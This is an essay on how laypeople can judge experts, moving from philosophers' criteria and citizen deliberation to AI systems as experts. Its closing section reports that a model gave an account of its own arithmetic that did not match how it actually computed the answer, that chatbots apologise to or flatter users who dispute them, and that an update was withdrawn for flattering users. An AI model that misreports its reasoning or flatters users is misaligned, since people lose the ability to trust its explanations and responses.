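Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful, partly because she asks an easier question. Voters need to find out whether the trustworthy scientists agree, rather than settle every dispute between two scientists. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can find this out.

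Her criteria for trusting a scientist cover expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism. For expertise, she ranks people on an eight-level scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, and scientists with a doctorate in some other field are only two levels higher. Near the top are those who regularly publish research in the field, those whose work other experts build on, and the field's leaders. Signs of dishonesty include taking money from an interested party, faking data, using statistics selectively and persistently misrepresenting opponents.

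The most original criterion is responsiveness, which means that scientists should submit their work to their peers, share their data and answer objections. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

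But the test is easy to pass. Anderson says that if the denier had answered that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, his reply would have had the form of a rational response. The reply would have been false, but a layperson could not tell. A layperson can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore objections, but not people who invent answers to them.

Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, using only what a citizen could find through the first few Google results, which led to Wikipedia. One survey of the scientific literature found that 75 per cent of papers accepted that humans were changing the climate, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of scientists, 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity was a significant cause. Thirty-two national academies of science agreed.

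The other side could offer the "Oregon Petition", which claimed 31,072 signatures from scientists who rejected the consensus. Only about 1,400 of the signatories said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 of these and found one active researcher and six people who said they would not sign again.

Anderson concludes that these judgements are easy to make, but she reports that many Americans were not making them. According to Gallup, the share who believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010. She blames news reports that gave a few dissenters equal space, people's tendency to live among and listen to those who agree with them, and the influence of political values on whom people trust. Intermediaries may be able to do some of the checking for the public.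 A Reuters Institute paper (2026) includes her criteria among its rules of thumb for journalists.

Climate change was also a favourable case because scientists had already reached a consensus and documented it in public. Where there is no such consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. Watson's *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) gives the same advice for disputes about facts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's vaccination committee advised against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 because it was uncertain about safety, while the American disease control agency recommended the vaccine. Watson says the two opinions cancelled each other out until the experts settled the matter. Suspending judgement is sound advice about what to believe, but a parent still had to decide whether to vaccinate, and waiting meant leaving the child unvaccinated.

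Grundmann raises a deeper objection to relying on consensus. Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree are experts, so a layperson must already know who the experts are. He proposes starting from science as an institution. When it works properly, it selects trained people, makes them compete and rewards them for criticising one another, so laypeople can assume its members are at least minimally expert and then look for agreement among them. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko. This solution seems reasonable for sciences that have produced working medicines and accurate forecasts. It helps less with a discipline that has the same degrees and journals but no successes an outsider could recognise.

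### Fields where only experts can find the experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise some of its successes. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because laypeople can see that aircraft rarely crash, which also gives them a reason to respect the profession's licences. He calls a field subtle if outsiders cannot tell good results from bad. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made nonsense.

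Laypeople can judge a field whose results they cannot check if a field whose results they can see depends on it. They cannot assess particle physics directly, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who design reactors rely on particle physicists. This dependence supports trust in the field as a whole more than in any particular finding.

A cognitive island is a subtle field that is also isolated, in that no obvious field depends on it. Only someone who already has the expertise can identify the experts in such a field. Nguyen's main candidates are morality and the appreciation of art, and he suspects that philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics may be islands too. He does not claim to have proved that any field is a perfect island.

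The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are useless, since anyone who could recognise one would not need the advice. Nguyen rejects this because most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. Someone who knows he tends to make offensive jokes can ask a friend whose judgement he has found sound in other matters. A student whose teacher keeps producing arguments that change his mind has some reason to think the teacher understands more than he does.

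But in all these cases people use their own judgement to choose their advisers, so mistakes can compound. Suppose Ann and Ben are each looking for a moral adviser, and that moral questions have right answers. Ann answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and Ben 40 per cent. They can choose between two advisers, one who is right 90 per cent of the time and one who is right 10 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben can't check the answers, so each picks the adviser they agree with more often.

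If everyone's mistakes are independent, Ann will agree with the good adviser on 58 per cent of questions and with the bad one on 42 per cent. For Ben the figures are reversed. After enough questions, Ann will choose the good adviser and Ben the bad one. If they then follow their advisers, Ann will be right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent. The gap between them will have grown from 20 percentage points to 80, even though Ben was as careful as Ann.

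Nguyen calls Ben's situation a runaway echo chamber. It can form without anyone being lazy or malicious, unlike the usual kind, in which a broadcaster teaches its audience to distrust everyone else. If Ben had been choosing an astronomer, a failed eclipse prediction would have warned him. On an island, where no such test exists, he would take his adviser's agreement as a sign that he was right.

Islands also leave the public without an expert who can settle moral disputes, because people with opposed moral views will choose different experts. Nguyen considers whether people could avoid this problem by listening to everyone equally. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, listening equally promoted true beliefs only on the assumption that confident people were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the beliefs that spread were the most entrenched ones.

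Nguyen and Anderson disagree less than they might seem to, because Nguyen does not think climate science is an island and Anderson does not claim her criteria would identify a moral expert. The difficult cases are fields that behave like islands for a while. Nguyen gives the example of high finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the specialists were doing. The crash was a test that everyone could understand, but it came after people had lost their money.

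### How well laypeople do in experiments

Only experiments can show how well laypeople use the evidence that philosophers identify as available to them. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 well-known findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. Other researchers had already repeated them, so the right answers were known. The participants read a short, plain-language description of each study before giving their answer and rating their confidence in it.

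The published version of *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports that laypeople correctly predicted whether a finding would hold up 59 per cent of the time. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, this rose to 67 per cent. Since 14 of the 27 findings held up, answering yes every time would have scored 52 per cent, so one layperson's opinion was only slightly more accurate than a uniform guess.

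The group as a whole did much better when its members agreed. Of the ten findings participants were most confident in, nine held up. The exception was a claim that people feel worse after comparing themselves with someone others like and respect. Of the four findings they were least confident in, none held up. Participants were divided on the other 13, of which five held up.

These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to many other fields. The findings were about ordinary human behaviour, which everyone has some experience of, while laypeople have no comparable experience of aircraft software or cancer drugs. The participants also judged claims, whereas Goldman's novice has to judge the people who make them. The rise from 59 to 67 per cent is perhaps the more useful result, because it suggests that laypeople can use a summary of the evidence that an expert has prepared for them.

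An experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson reports, comes closer to Goldman's problem. Participants saw a photograph of a supposed author on climate science, strong academic credentials and a quotation, then said whether this was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert. The credentials stayed the same, but some quotations called global warming a high risk and others a low one. The researchers compared people who favoured equality and collective action with people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

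| Participants' values | Accepted the author as an expert if the quotation said high risk | Accepted the author as an expert if it said low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and collective action | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchy and individual freedom | 23% | 86% |

Both groups let the author's conclusion influence what they thought of his expertise. This can be rational, because a person with good grounds for thinking a claim false has some reason to doubt anyone who makes it. But a novice in Goldman's sense has no such grounds, and most of the participants were presumably novices in climate science. They behaved rather like Ben, although they could have consulted climate science's public records. Kahan and colleagues argue that people on both sides are willing to follow scientific opinion but form different beliefs about what it is.

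The experiment shows how people react to a brief quotation, and they might do better if they had time to search, as Anderson's citizen has. It is still a reason to look up a scientist's publications and funding before learning which side she is on.

### Which experts laypeople can judge

Laypeople can judge experts best when the experts' work regularly produces results that anyone can recognise. Pilots, astronomers, weather forecasters and mechanics all produce such results, although these are often better evidence about the profession than about one member of it. Laypeople can also judge scientists whose work they cannot follow, if other successful fields rely on that work or if a large and quarrelsome scientific community has publicly reached a consensus.

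A juror who hears two doctors disagree can check who pays them, what they have published and whether most specialists take one side. These checks work much less well for a new question on which qualified people still disagree. If the specialists are divided and both doctors are well qualified and well paid, the juror may have no good reason to believe one over the other.

The methods also fail when experts work in private. Anderson's criteria depend on publications, open data and published replies to criticism. The Boeing engineers who knew how MCAS behaved published nothing about it, so no passenger could have applied her criteria to them. Laypeople then have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to make the information public.

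The same expert may be easy to judge on one question and impossible on another. Patients' survival can show whether a cancer specialist's forecasts are accurate. But if she says that three more months of life are worth the side effects of the treatment, no track record can show whether she is right.

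## Who chooses the destination: citizens, experts and the pilot analogy

In January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump became president, *The New Yorker* published a cartoon by Will McPhail in which a man stands up in an aircraft cabin and says, "These smug pilots have lost touch with regular passengers like us." He asks who thinks he should fly the plane, and the other passengers raise their hands. Many readers took it as a joke about Trump's voters. If passengers are right to leave the flying to trained pilots, it seems that voters are wrong to overrule economists or epidemiologists.

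A common objection is that pilots don't choose where the plane goes. *The false choice*, a blog post about the cartoon, points out that pilots fly where the passengers bought tickets to go, and that a pilot who went anywhere else would be a hijacker. One reader replied that passengers can buy tickets only to places an airline has decided to serve. Whoever draws up the options has a good deal of control over the choice, even if somebody else makes it.

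A pilot also asks very little of the passengers. Oliver Traldi notes in an essay for American Compass that if all goes well, they don't have to change what they believe or do. By contrast, an epidemiologist who recommends a lockdown asks a whole country to change its behaviour.

The analogy also leaves out disagreement about the destination, which is the hardest part of politics. Passengers choose their flight, so nearly everyone on a plane to Lisbon wants to go there. Citizens who want lower taxes share a country with citizens who want better hospitals, and few of them can leave. They need a way to agree on a destination, or at least to accept one they voted against, and knowing how to fly does not help with that.

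### Plato's captain and Aristotle's dinner guest

The pilot analogy is about 2,400 years old. In Book VI of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation. A true captain must study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but these sailors would call him a useless stargazer. Plato was describing democratic politics as he saw it in Athens.

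Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, cites the philosopher James Altham's reply that mastering navigation does not give a captain the right to decide where the ship should go. The captain knows which routes are possible and where the rocks are, but the destination is a separate question. Plato would probably have rejected this. He thought philosophers could come to know what is good, so his ideal rulers would be experts on the destination too. Altham's reply works against experts who know only about means, such as engineers and economists.

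In Book III of his *Politics*, Aristotle considered the view that only doctors can judge a doctor. He answered that in some crafts the user judges the product better than its maker does. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a ship's captain judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. Lane notes that the guest, unlike the captain, is not an expert.

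Aristotle's argument, like a regulator's reliance on complaints, covers only faults that users can notice. Someone living in a house knows that the kitchen is too dark, but she may not know that the wiring is about to start a fire.

Aristotle also thought that many ordinary people might judge better together than a few excellent ones, because each contributes something different. In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for trusting majorities. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. People who want experts to rule tend to think that real voters are more likely to pick the worse policy.

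### The case for guardianship

Guardianship means rule by those held to know best, without control by the governed. Its defenders point out that nobody would let patients vote on a diagnosis. A bad government can kill far more people than a bad doctor, so it seems strange to them to demand less competence from those who choose a government. Plato tried to prevent guardians from ruling for their own benefit by having them train for decades and own no private property, so that they would have little to gain from corruption.

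The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a milder modern proposal. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he calls democracy "just a hammer", a tool that people should replace if they find a better one. Christensen and colleagues explain that he suggests giving the vote only to citizens who pass a test of competence. Those voters would still control the government, unlike the subjects of Plato's guardians, but other citizens would have no say in it.

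The case against ordinary voters relies heavily on what economists call rational ignorance. If the better party's victory would be worth £1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, then choosing well is worth a hundredth of a penny to her. She therefore has no selfish reason to spend an evening reading about tax policy. Surveys suggest that many people don't, as between 30 and 60 per cent of Americans have given wrong answers to basic questions about politics for about sixty years.

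Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that this picture of voters is too crude. If the voter cares about other people, she counts their gains too. When 50 million people would each gain £1,000, the expected benefit of her vote is £5,000, which is worth an evening's reading. The theory also predicts that educated people, who are best placed to work out the odds, will know no more about politics than anyone else, but they do know more.

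Christiano adds that voters, like Hardwig's laypeople, can rely on what others know. A voter may do badly in a quiz on politics and still vote sensibly because she follows a well-informed friend or union. This is only a partial defence, since she has to choose the right friend or union to follow.

His best evidence is what happened when governments gave or denied people the vote. The economic historian Gavin Wright found that after Southern states disenfranchised Black Americans in the late 19th century, Black people and poor whites lost school funding and other public resources. Much of this returned soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed barriers such as literacy tests. Southern officials used those tests to keep Black people from voting, which is not Brennan's purpose. But because affluent and educated people do better on political questions, even an honest test would probably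 produce a richer electorate, and politicians would have less reason to help those who failed it.

Christensen and colleagues suggest that democracies also manage with poorly informed voters by leaving many decisions to courts, central banks and other expert bodies. A parliament can tell a central bank to keep inflation low, then review the results and change the law if they are bad. Hardoš (2014), in *‘Expert Review’*, compares such arrangements to judicial review, in which unelected judges check laws without replacing the legislature. Expert bodies differ from guardians as long as elected politicians can take back the power they delegated.

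The philosopher David Estlund grants that turning some issues over to the right experts might lead to more justice and prosperity, but he denies that this would give the experts a right to rule. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his diet. Estlund holds that political authority has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

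Critics reply that laypeople have some ways of identifying experts. Brennan adds that reasonable people also disagree about how to apply democratic principles, so Estlund's test might rule out democracy too. These are serious objections to his test, but they do less to weaken his basic point that expertise alone doesn't give someone authority over others. A nutritionist would have no right to control what her neighbours eat, even if they all agreed that she was excellent.

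In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl addressed what may be the strongest case for guardianship. Few citizens understand nuclear strategy, and a mistake could kill millions. Dahl replied that decisions about these weapons depend on values and attitudes to risk as well as technical knowledge. A strategist can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but nobody can work out from that estimate whether a state may threaten to kill civilians, or how much risk of nuclear war it should run to make an invasion less likely. Strategists have no special training in such questions, though Dahl thought Americans had largely left the decisions to a small group anyway.

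Experts may not notice when they are answering a question about values. Lane quotes Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health during the Covid-19 pandemic, looking back on how public health specialists had approached it. "You attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life," he said, and no value to whether this ruins the economy or keeps children out of school. Collins thought many of the people making recommendations had this mindset.

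### Lippmann's outsiders and Dewey's shoe

Even if citizens should have a say, the American journalist Walter Lippmann thought they could realistically do very little. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he called the citizen who is competent in all public affairs a fiction, since nobody has time to follow more than a few of them. In his view, insiders govern, and the public can usefully step in only when insiders cannot settle a dispute, by backing one side. It has to choose by rough signs, such as which side is willing to submit to an open inquiry.

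The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Experts who lose touch with the public therefore lose information they need. Dewey also thought that people discover what they want partly by talking to one another. Christensen and colleagues note that he cared less about the majority vote than about the debate before it, in which people may change their views to meet a minority's objections.

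Suppose a city's last bus leaves the hospital ten minutes before the late shift ends. A transport planner could miss this for years, while every nurse on the shift knows it. Lippmann would have the nurses wait for a public row between the bus company and its critics and then support one side. Dewey would have them help decide what the timetable is for. Dewey's approach would probably produce a better timetable, but it would also take up the nurses' free time, and Lippmann argued that the same people would have to do this for schools, water, tax and everything else.

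The shoe analogy also fits large technical systems poorly. The wearer feels the pinch soon after putting the shoe on and can buy another pair. A city that builds the wrong power station may be stuck with it for forty years, and the station's smoke may harm people in the next county who had no say. For decisions like these, citizens have to judge what they want before they feel the effects.

### Dividing aims from means

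Christiano proposed in 2012 that citizens choose the aims of society and experts help to find the means. In his view, citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims. According to *Values Only Voting* (2017), a blog post critical of the proposal, he leaves it to legislators to devise the means and put them into practice. Voters would only have to decide how much they care about wages compared with other things, for example, and not whether tariffs raise wages, which would take years of study.

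Electricity is a good test, because nobody can make power cuts impossible. Reserve power stations make cuts rarer but cost money even when they stand idle. Planners can compare the cost of a little more reserve with the value of the electricity it would supply during shortages:

hours of shortage worth accepting = yearly cost of one kilowatt of reserve ÷ value of one kilowatt-hour in a shortage

If a kilowatt of reserve costs £50 a year and people value a kilowatt-hour during a shortage at £20, the best reliability standard is two and a half hours of shortage a year. At £50 it is one hour, and at £10 it is five. The British government used a calculation of this kind in 2013 to set its standard of three hours a year.

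Engineers and accountants can work out the cost of a power station, but the £20 is harder to classify. Researchers can ask households what they would pay to avoid a power cut, but poor households will offer less because they have less money, and an average obscures the greater harm to someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The formula also treats one three-hour cut on a January night as no worse than three one-hour cuts in June, and it doesn't specify which districts lose power first. An engineer who makes these choices while looking for the best means also decides much of what the system is for.

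Asking citizens for their aims in advance would not have prevented this. Most would have said they wanted reliable, cheap and clean electricity, and the engineer still would not have known how many hours to plan for. Many could not have been more precise, because how much reliability people want depends partly on what it costs. Lane concludes that aims and means are too intertwined for citizens to settle the aims first and then leave the means to experts.

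The best reply is that Christiano's idea of a basic aim includes the trade-offs between values and limits on what the state may do in pursuing those values. So when the engineers find that reliability competes with cost, they should bring that choice back to the public or its representatives. They might offer three plans, each showing the monthly bill, the expected hours without power and the order in which districts would be cut off. Citizens can choose between these without knowing how to run a power station. If a new trade-off turns up later, the engineers should consult the public or its representatives again.

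The philosopher Cristina Lafont objected that laws are more than means to an end because they also define people's rights and freedoms. A law that let the grid operator switch off people's heating remotely might prevent power cuts at very little cost, but citizens could reasonably want to debate it because it limits their freedom. Christiano can accommodate this objection by treating that freedom as one of the limits that citizens set. Lafont later accepted that experts can give technical advice, as long as they don't impose their own values.

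The reply does not ensure that experts will recognise a trade-off when they make one. Someone who has counted expected hours of shortage for twenty years may not think of using that measure as a choice. Citizens will not ask for the decision back if they don't know anyone has made it, so they need rival experts, or users with different needs, to point it out.

### The Texas electricity polls

Texas tried something close to this in the 1990s. The state's utility regulator required electricity companies to take customers' preferences into account when they planned new supplies. Most customers had no settled preferences about power stations, and the public meetings mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. So between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject.

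*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes how the polls worked. Pollsters telephoned a random sample of roughly 800 to 1,500 people in each area, asked them about electricity and invited them to a meeting lasting up to a weekend. About 200 people attended each meeting, and the organisers paid them $150 to $200. Participants received a briefing beforehand, discussed it in groups of 12 to 20, put their questions to panels of experts and then answered the original questions again.

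They learned a good deal, though not on every question. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which energy source produced most electricity rose from 20 to 68 per cent. In Houston, the share who knew which group of customers used the most electricity fell from 70 to 58 per cent.

Their opinions changed too. Across the eight polls, the share willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 per cent. The amounts were small, $2 to $5 a month according to Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). In Houston, a majority at first refused to pay anything more but eventually accepted at least $6.50 a month, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

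The first three polls asked very similar questions, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives average support, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after each meeting.

| Policy | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce demand through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Use renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Build fossil fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
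| Import power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |

Support for renewable energy fell slightly, although more people were willing to pay for it. Luskin and colleagues think that participants began with unrealistic hopes and then learned about its cost and possible reliability problems. Participants still wanted some renewable energy, but as part of a mix of energy sources. That preference is more useful to an engineer than enthusiasm for wind and solar power, and it suggests that participants did more than absorb an environmental message.

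*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) found that participants' values changed much less than their choices between energy sources. This fits Christiano's division rather well, since people mostly kept their aims and changed their minds about means. But after the meetings they attached less importance to the lowest possible price, sometimes much less. Some seem to have revised an aim once they saw what a little more money would buy, as Lane would expect.

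The polls were much less informative about power cuts. Participants rated minimizing outages as important both before and after deliberating, but Lehr and colleagues did not see any of the small groups discuss it. They suspected that people expected the supply to stay reliable. In February 2021 a winter storm killed more than 200 people and left millions of Texans without power, many of them for days.

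The companies and the regulator took the results seriously. The regulator's chairman had sat on one of the expert panels at the first poll. In 1999 the Texas legislature required a minimum amount of renewable energy, and by 2003 the state had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity. Luskin and colleagues call the wind investments a direct result of the polls. That is probably too strong, because federal tax credits and the steady winds of West Texas gave companies other reasons to build. The people making the claim also had a stake in it. Fishkin and Luskin ran a research centre that received fees from the "Deliberative Polling" trademark, and some of Lehr's co-authors had helped stage the events.

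Low attendance is another reason for caution. On average, fewer than 8 per cent of the people the pollsters tried to interview attended a meeting. Those who came differed from the other interviewees on only 6 per cent of the policy questions, but this comparison leaves out everyone who refused the interview. The polls also had no control group, although nothing else happening at the time would obviously have changed people's minds about electricity.

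More recent assemblies have often worked for longer on broader questions. In 2025 France brought together about 130 citizens, chosen by lot, to consider how to organise children's days and weeks. They met over several weekends from June to November and recommended, among other things, that secondary school pupils start later. School hours raise the same difficulty as power cuts. Specialists can say how much sleep teenagers need, but a later start also affects parents' work, school buses and afternoon sport, and sleep research cannot determine how much each of these matters. The assembly was only advisory, so the government could ignore its recommendations.

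### Who chooses the briefing experts

People who learn about a subject in a weekend depend heavily on whoever teaches them. In *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), O'Malley, who had helped run a citizens' jury experiment, calls the choice of experts "highly significant". An organiser might get the result they want without lying, by inviting three good speakers for one side and a dull one for the other.

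The Texas organisers had a reasonable defence against this. Committees that included consumer groups, environmentalists, the oil industry and large industrial users prepared the briefing materials, and every member had to agree that they were fair. Across the eight polls, 231 experts spoke, and 141 appeared only once. Since opinions moved in similar directions in different cities, one charismatic speaker cannot explain the results.

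But repeating a poll does not remove a bias that all the organisers share. The companies paid for all eight polls, and the committees consisted of groups that already had a position on energy. If none of these groups had much to say about power cuts, the participants were unlikely to hear much about them. Allowing citizens to call their own witnesses would help, although they first have to realise that something is missing. Opponents of the organisers could also be allowed to run a second panel on the same question with experts they choose. If the two panels reach different conclusions, the public at least knows that the choice of experts mattered.

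## What changes when the expert is a computer

Many people now ask a computer questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a library. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) were mostly hopeful about computers. Donald Michie had helped to found AI research in Britain, and both men expected computers to help end poverty and disease. But they also warned that technical systems were becoming so complicated that their operators would soon lack the knowledge to control them.

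Some of their evidence came from control rooms. When the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania broke down in 1979, 100 to 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not work out what was happening. At a Dutch steel mill, new automation reduced output. The operators did not fully understand the controlling computer, so they stepped in too late and sometimes left the controls unattended.

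### Four million chess positions

The chess program in their book was harmless, but it shows the problem more clearly. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions. Thompson had made a computer work backwards through some four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. He had not taught the program any strategy, so during a game it looked up each position and made the move listed.

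Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against the program. Hans Berliner had been world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day was the champion of Canada. Every position they faced was a theoretical win for them, but neither won after many attempts. Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending so that the king can protect the rook. The program kept separating the two pieces, and each time it held out. The masters wanted to know why, but nobody could explain a move except by saying that it was in the table.

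Berliner and Day were experts at chess, but compared with the table, they were laypeople in this ending. They could not learn much from it either, because it listed moves without explaining them. Study could narrow the gap, though. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to beat the program within the 50 moves the rules allowed, but he studied the ending and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

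### The human window

A chess program can also work the opposite way, by storing very little and calculating ahead through the possible replies. It can print every position it examined, but there may be a million or a hundred million of them. Michie and Johnston estimated that the brain makes about 20 simple discriminations a second. At one discrimination per position, a person would need about 14 hours to check a million positions, and nearly two months without sleep to check a hundred million.

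The table gives too little explanation and the printout gives far too much. Michie and Johnston called the narrow range between them the "human window". A system in this range uses roughly as much memory and calculation as a person does, and it stores its knowledge in concepts people use, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. This is separate from how well the system performs, since a weak program can be just as hard to understand as a strong one.

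They accepted that a system built to fit the window would perform less well, and thought the loss worthwhile because computers were getting cheaper while people were not. They did not require every program to fit, since a manager whose software schedules jobs well has little reason to examine how it works. But if a defence system reports 20 approaching Russian missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask for the reasons and reject them if they are bad. In their words, a system's decisions should be "scrutable but refutable". In 1979 and 1980 American forces received three false alerts of a Soviet attack within eight months. One came from a tape meant for an exercise and another from the failure of a single chip.

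Michie and Johnston put their hopes in expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. Mycin, which advised doctors on infections, could show how it had reached a conclusion. Another program diagnosed acute abdominal pain and could have saved lives, but it gave no explanations, and doctors used it only because their superiors insisted.

### From rules to neural networks

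AI developers have since moved away from written rules. Specialists found it hard to turn what they knew into rules, and the rules failed in cases nobody had foreseen. The leading systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by a computer rather than chosen by a programmer. During training, the computer adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs, using vast amounts of text and other data. A doctor who disagreed with Mycin could look for the faulty rule, but a neural network contains no list of rules to search.

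A system is opaque when people cannot follow its workings well enough to see why it gave a result. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, pointed out that opacity depends on who is looking and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. Modern AI is unusual because even the people who built it cannot fully explain its answers.

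Unlike Thompson's table, a chatbot will readily give reasons in terms of goals and risks. Its explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer, even if it looks like what Michie and Johnston wanted. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another calculated the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Likewise, a flaw that a doctor finds in a chatbot's explanation may not be a flaw in its diagnosis.

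Users can also argue with a chatbot, but its replies are hard to interpret. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through 2,310 scripted conversations in which a user disputed the first answer, often with only a remark such as "That's completely false." The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, but in 85 per cent they apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side. They left the claim unchanged in 59 per cent of the replies that contained an apology. One small model dropped its claim 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

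A system should stand by its first answer only if that answer was right, so these figures do not measure how good the systems are. But the behavior they record makes it harder to apply Anderson's test of whether an expert responds to criticism. A user cannot take an apology as a sign that the objection was good, or a change of answer as a sign that the new one is better.

### Which supports for trust carry over

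Passengers trust pilots without understanding what they are doing, so opacity alone is no reason to distrust a computer. Licences, track records, shared risk, legal liability and independent colleagues all support trust in human experts, but they apply to AI to very different degrees.

In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, the Edinburgh researcher Henry Thompson (1985) argued that no test could qualify a specialised computer system for important work as a licence qualifies a doctor or a pilot. The people who write the test share the designers' idea of what matters, so they leave out whatever the designers left out. In 1960, for example, an American early-warning system raised an alert when its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The system was working as specified, and no number of simulated missile attacks would have revealed the fault. Examinations for people have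 gaps too, but examiners assume that a qualified pilot will notice something odd that the syllabus did not cover.

Today's AI systems are far more general than those Thompson had in mind, and some get high marks on medical licensing questions. But those marks are weaker evidence of competence than they would be for a person, because someone who can answer hundreds of questions about heart disease has usually also spent years around patients, while a model can get the same marks without that experience. An AI licence would therefore need tests of the actual work, such as taking a history from a confused patient.

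Track records carry over best from human experts to computers. A hospital can run an AI system on 100,000 old scans and compare the results with what doctors later found, which gives it far more evidence than it could get about one surgeon. But the record is a reliable guide only to cases like the ones in it. Suppose a system misreads 2 per cent of scans from one type of machine and 30 per cent from another. If only 5 per cent of the test scans came from the second type, the overall error rate will be 3.4 per cent. A hospital that takes half its scans with the second type will have an error rate of 16 per cent, even though the system is the same and the test was done honestly.

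A company can replace a model overnight and keep its name, so the system people use is often not the one that earned the record. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users excessively, even though the company's test results had looked good. Regulators could treat a new version of a medical AI like a pilot moving to a different aircraft, and require it to repeat the tests before anyone relies on the old version's record.

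A program does not share a patient's fate, since it loses nothing when the patient dies. But passengers trust aircraft mechanics who do not share their fate either. The company that sells the program can lose money and customers, but only if somebody traces the harm to the program.

Legal liability can still apply when the expert is a computer, but it has to fall on people or companies. Michie and Johnston imagined a doctor in a malpractice case who could tell the court only that he had followed the computer's instructions. Rosenberg quoted her supervisor, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's output. In a simple case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the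 tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a computer's wrong diagnosis, because a company trained the system, a hospital bought it and a doctor accepted its answer, and each can blame the others. The patient may also be unable to show what went wrong inside the system. Under a European Union directive adopted in 2024, which counts software as a product, courts must presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

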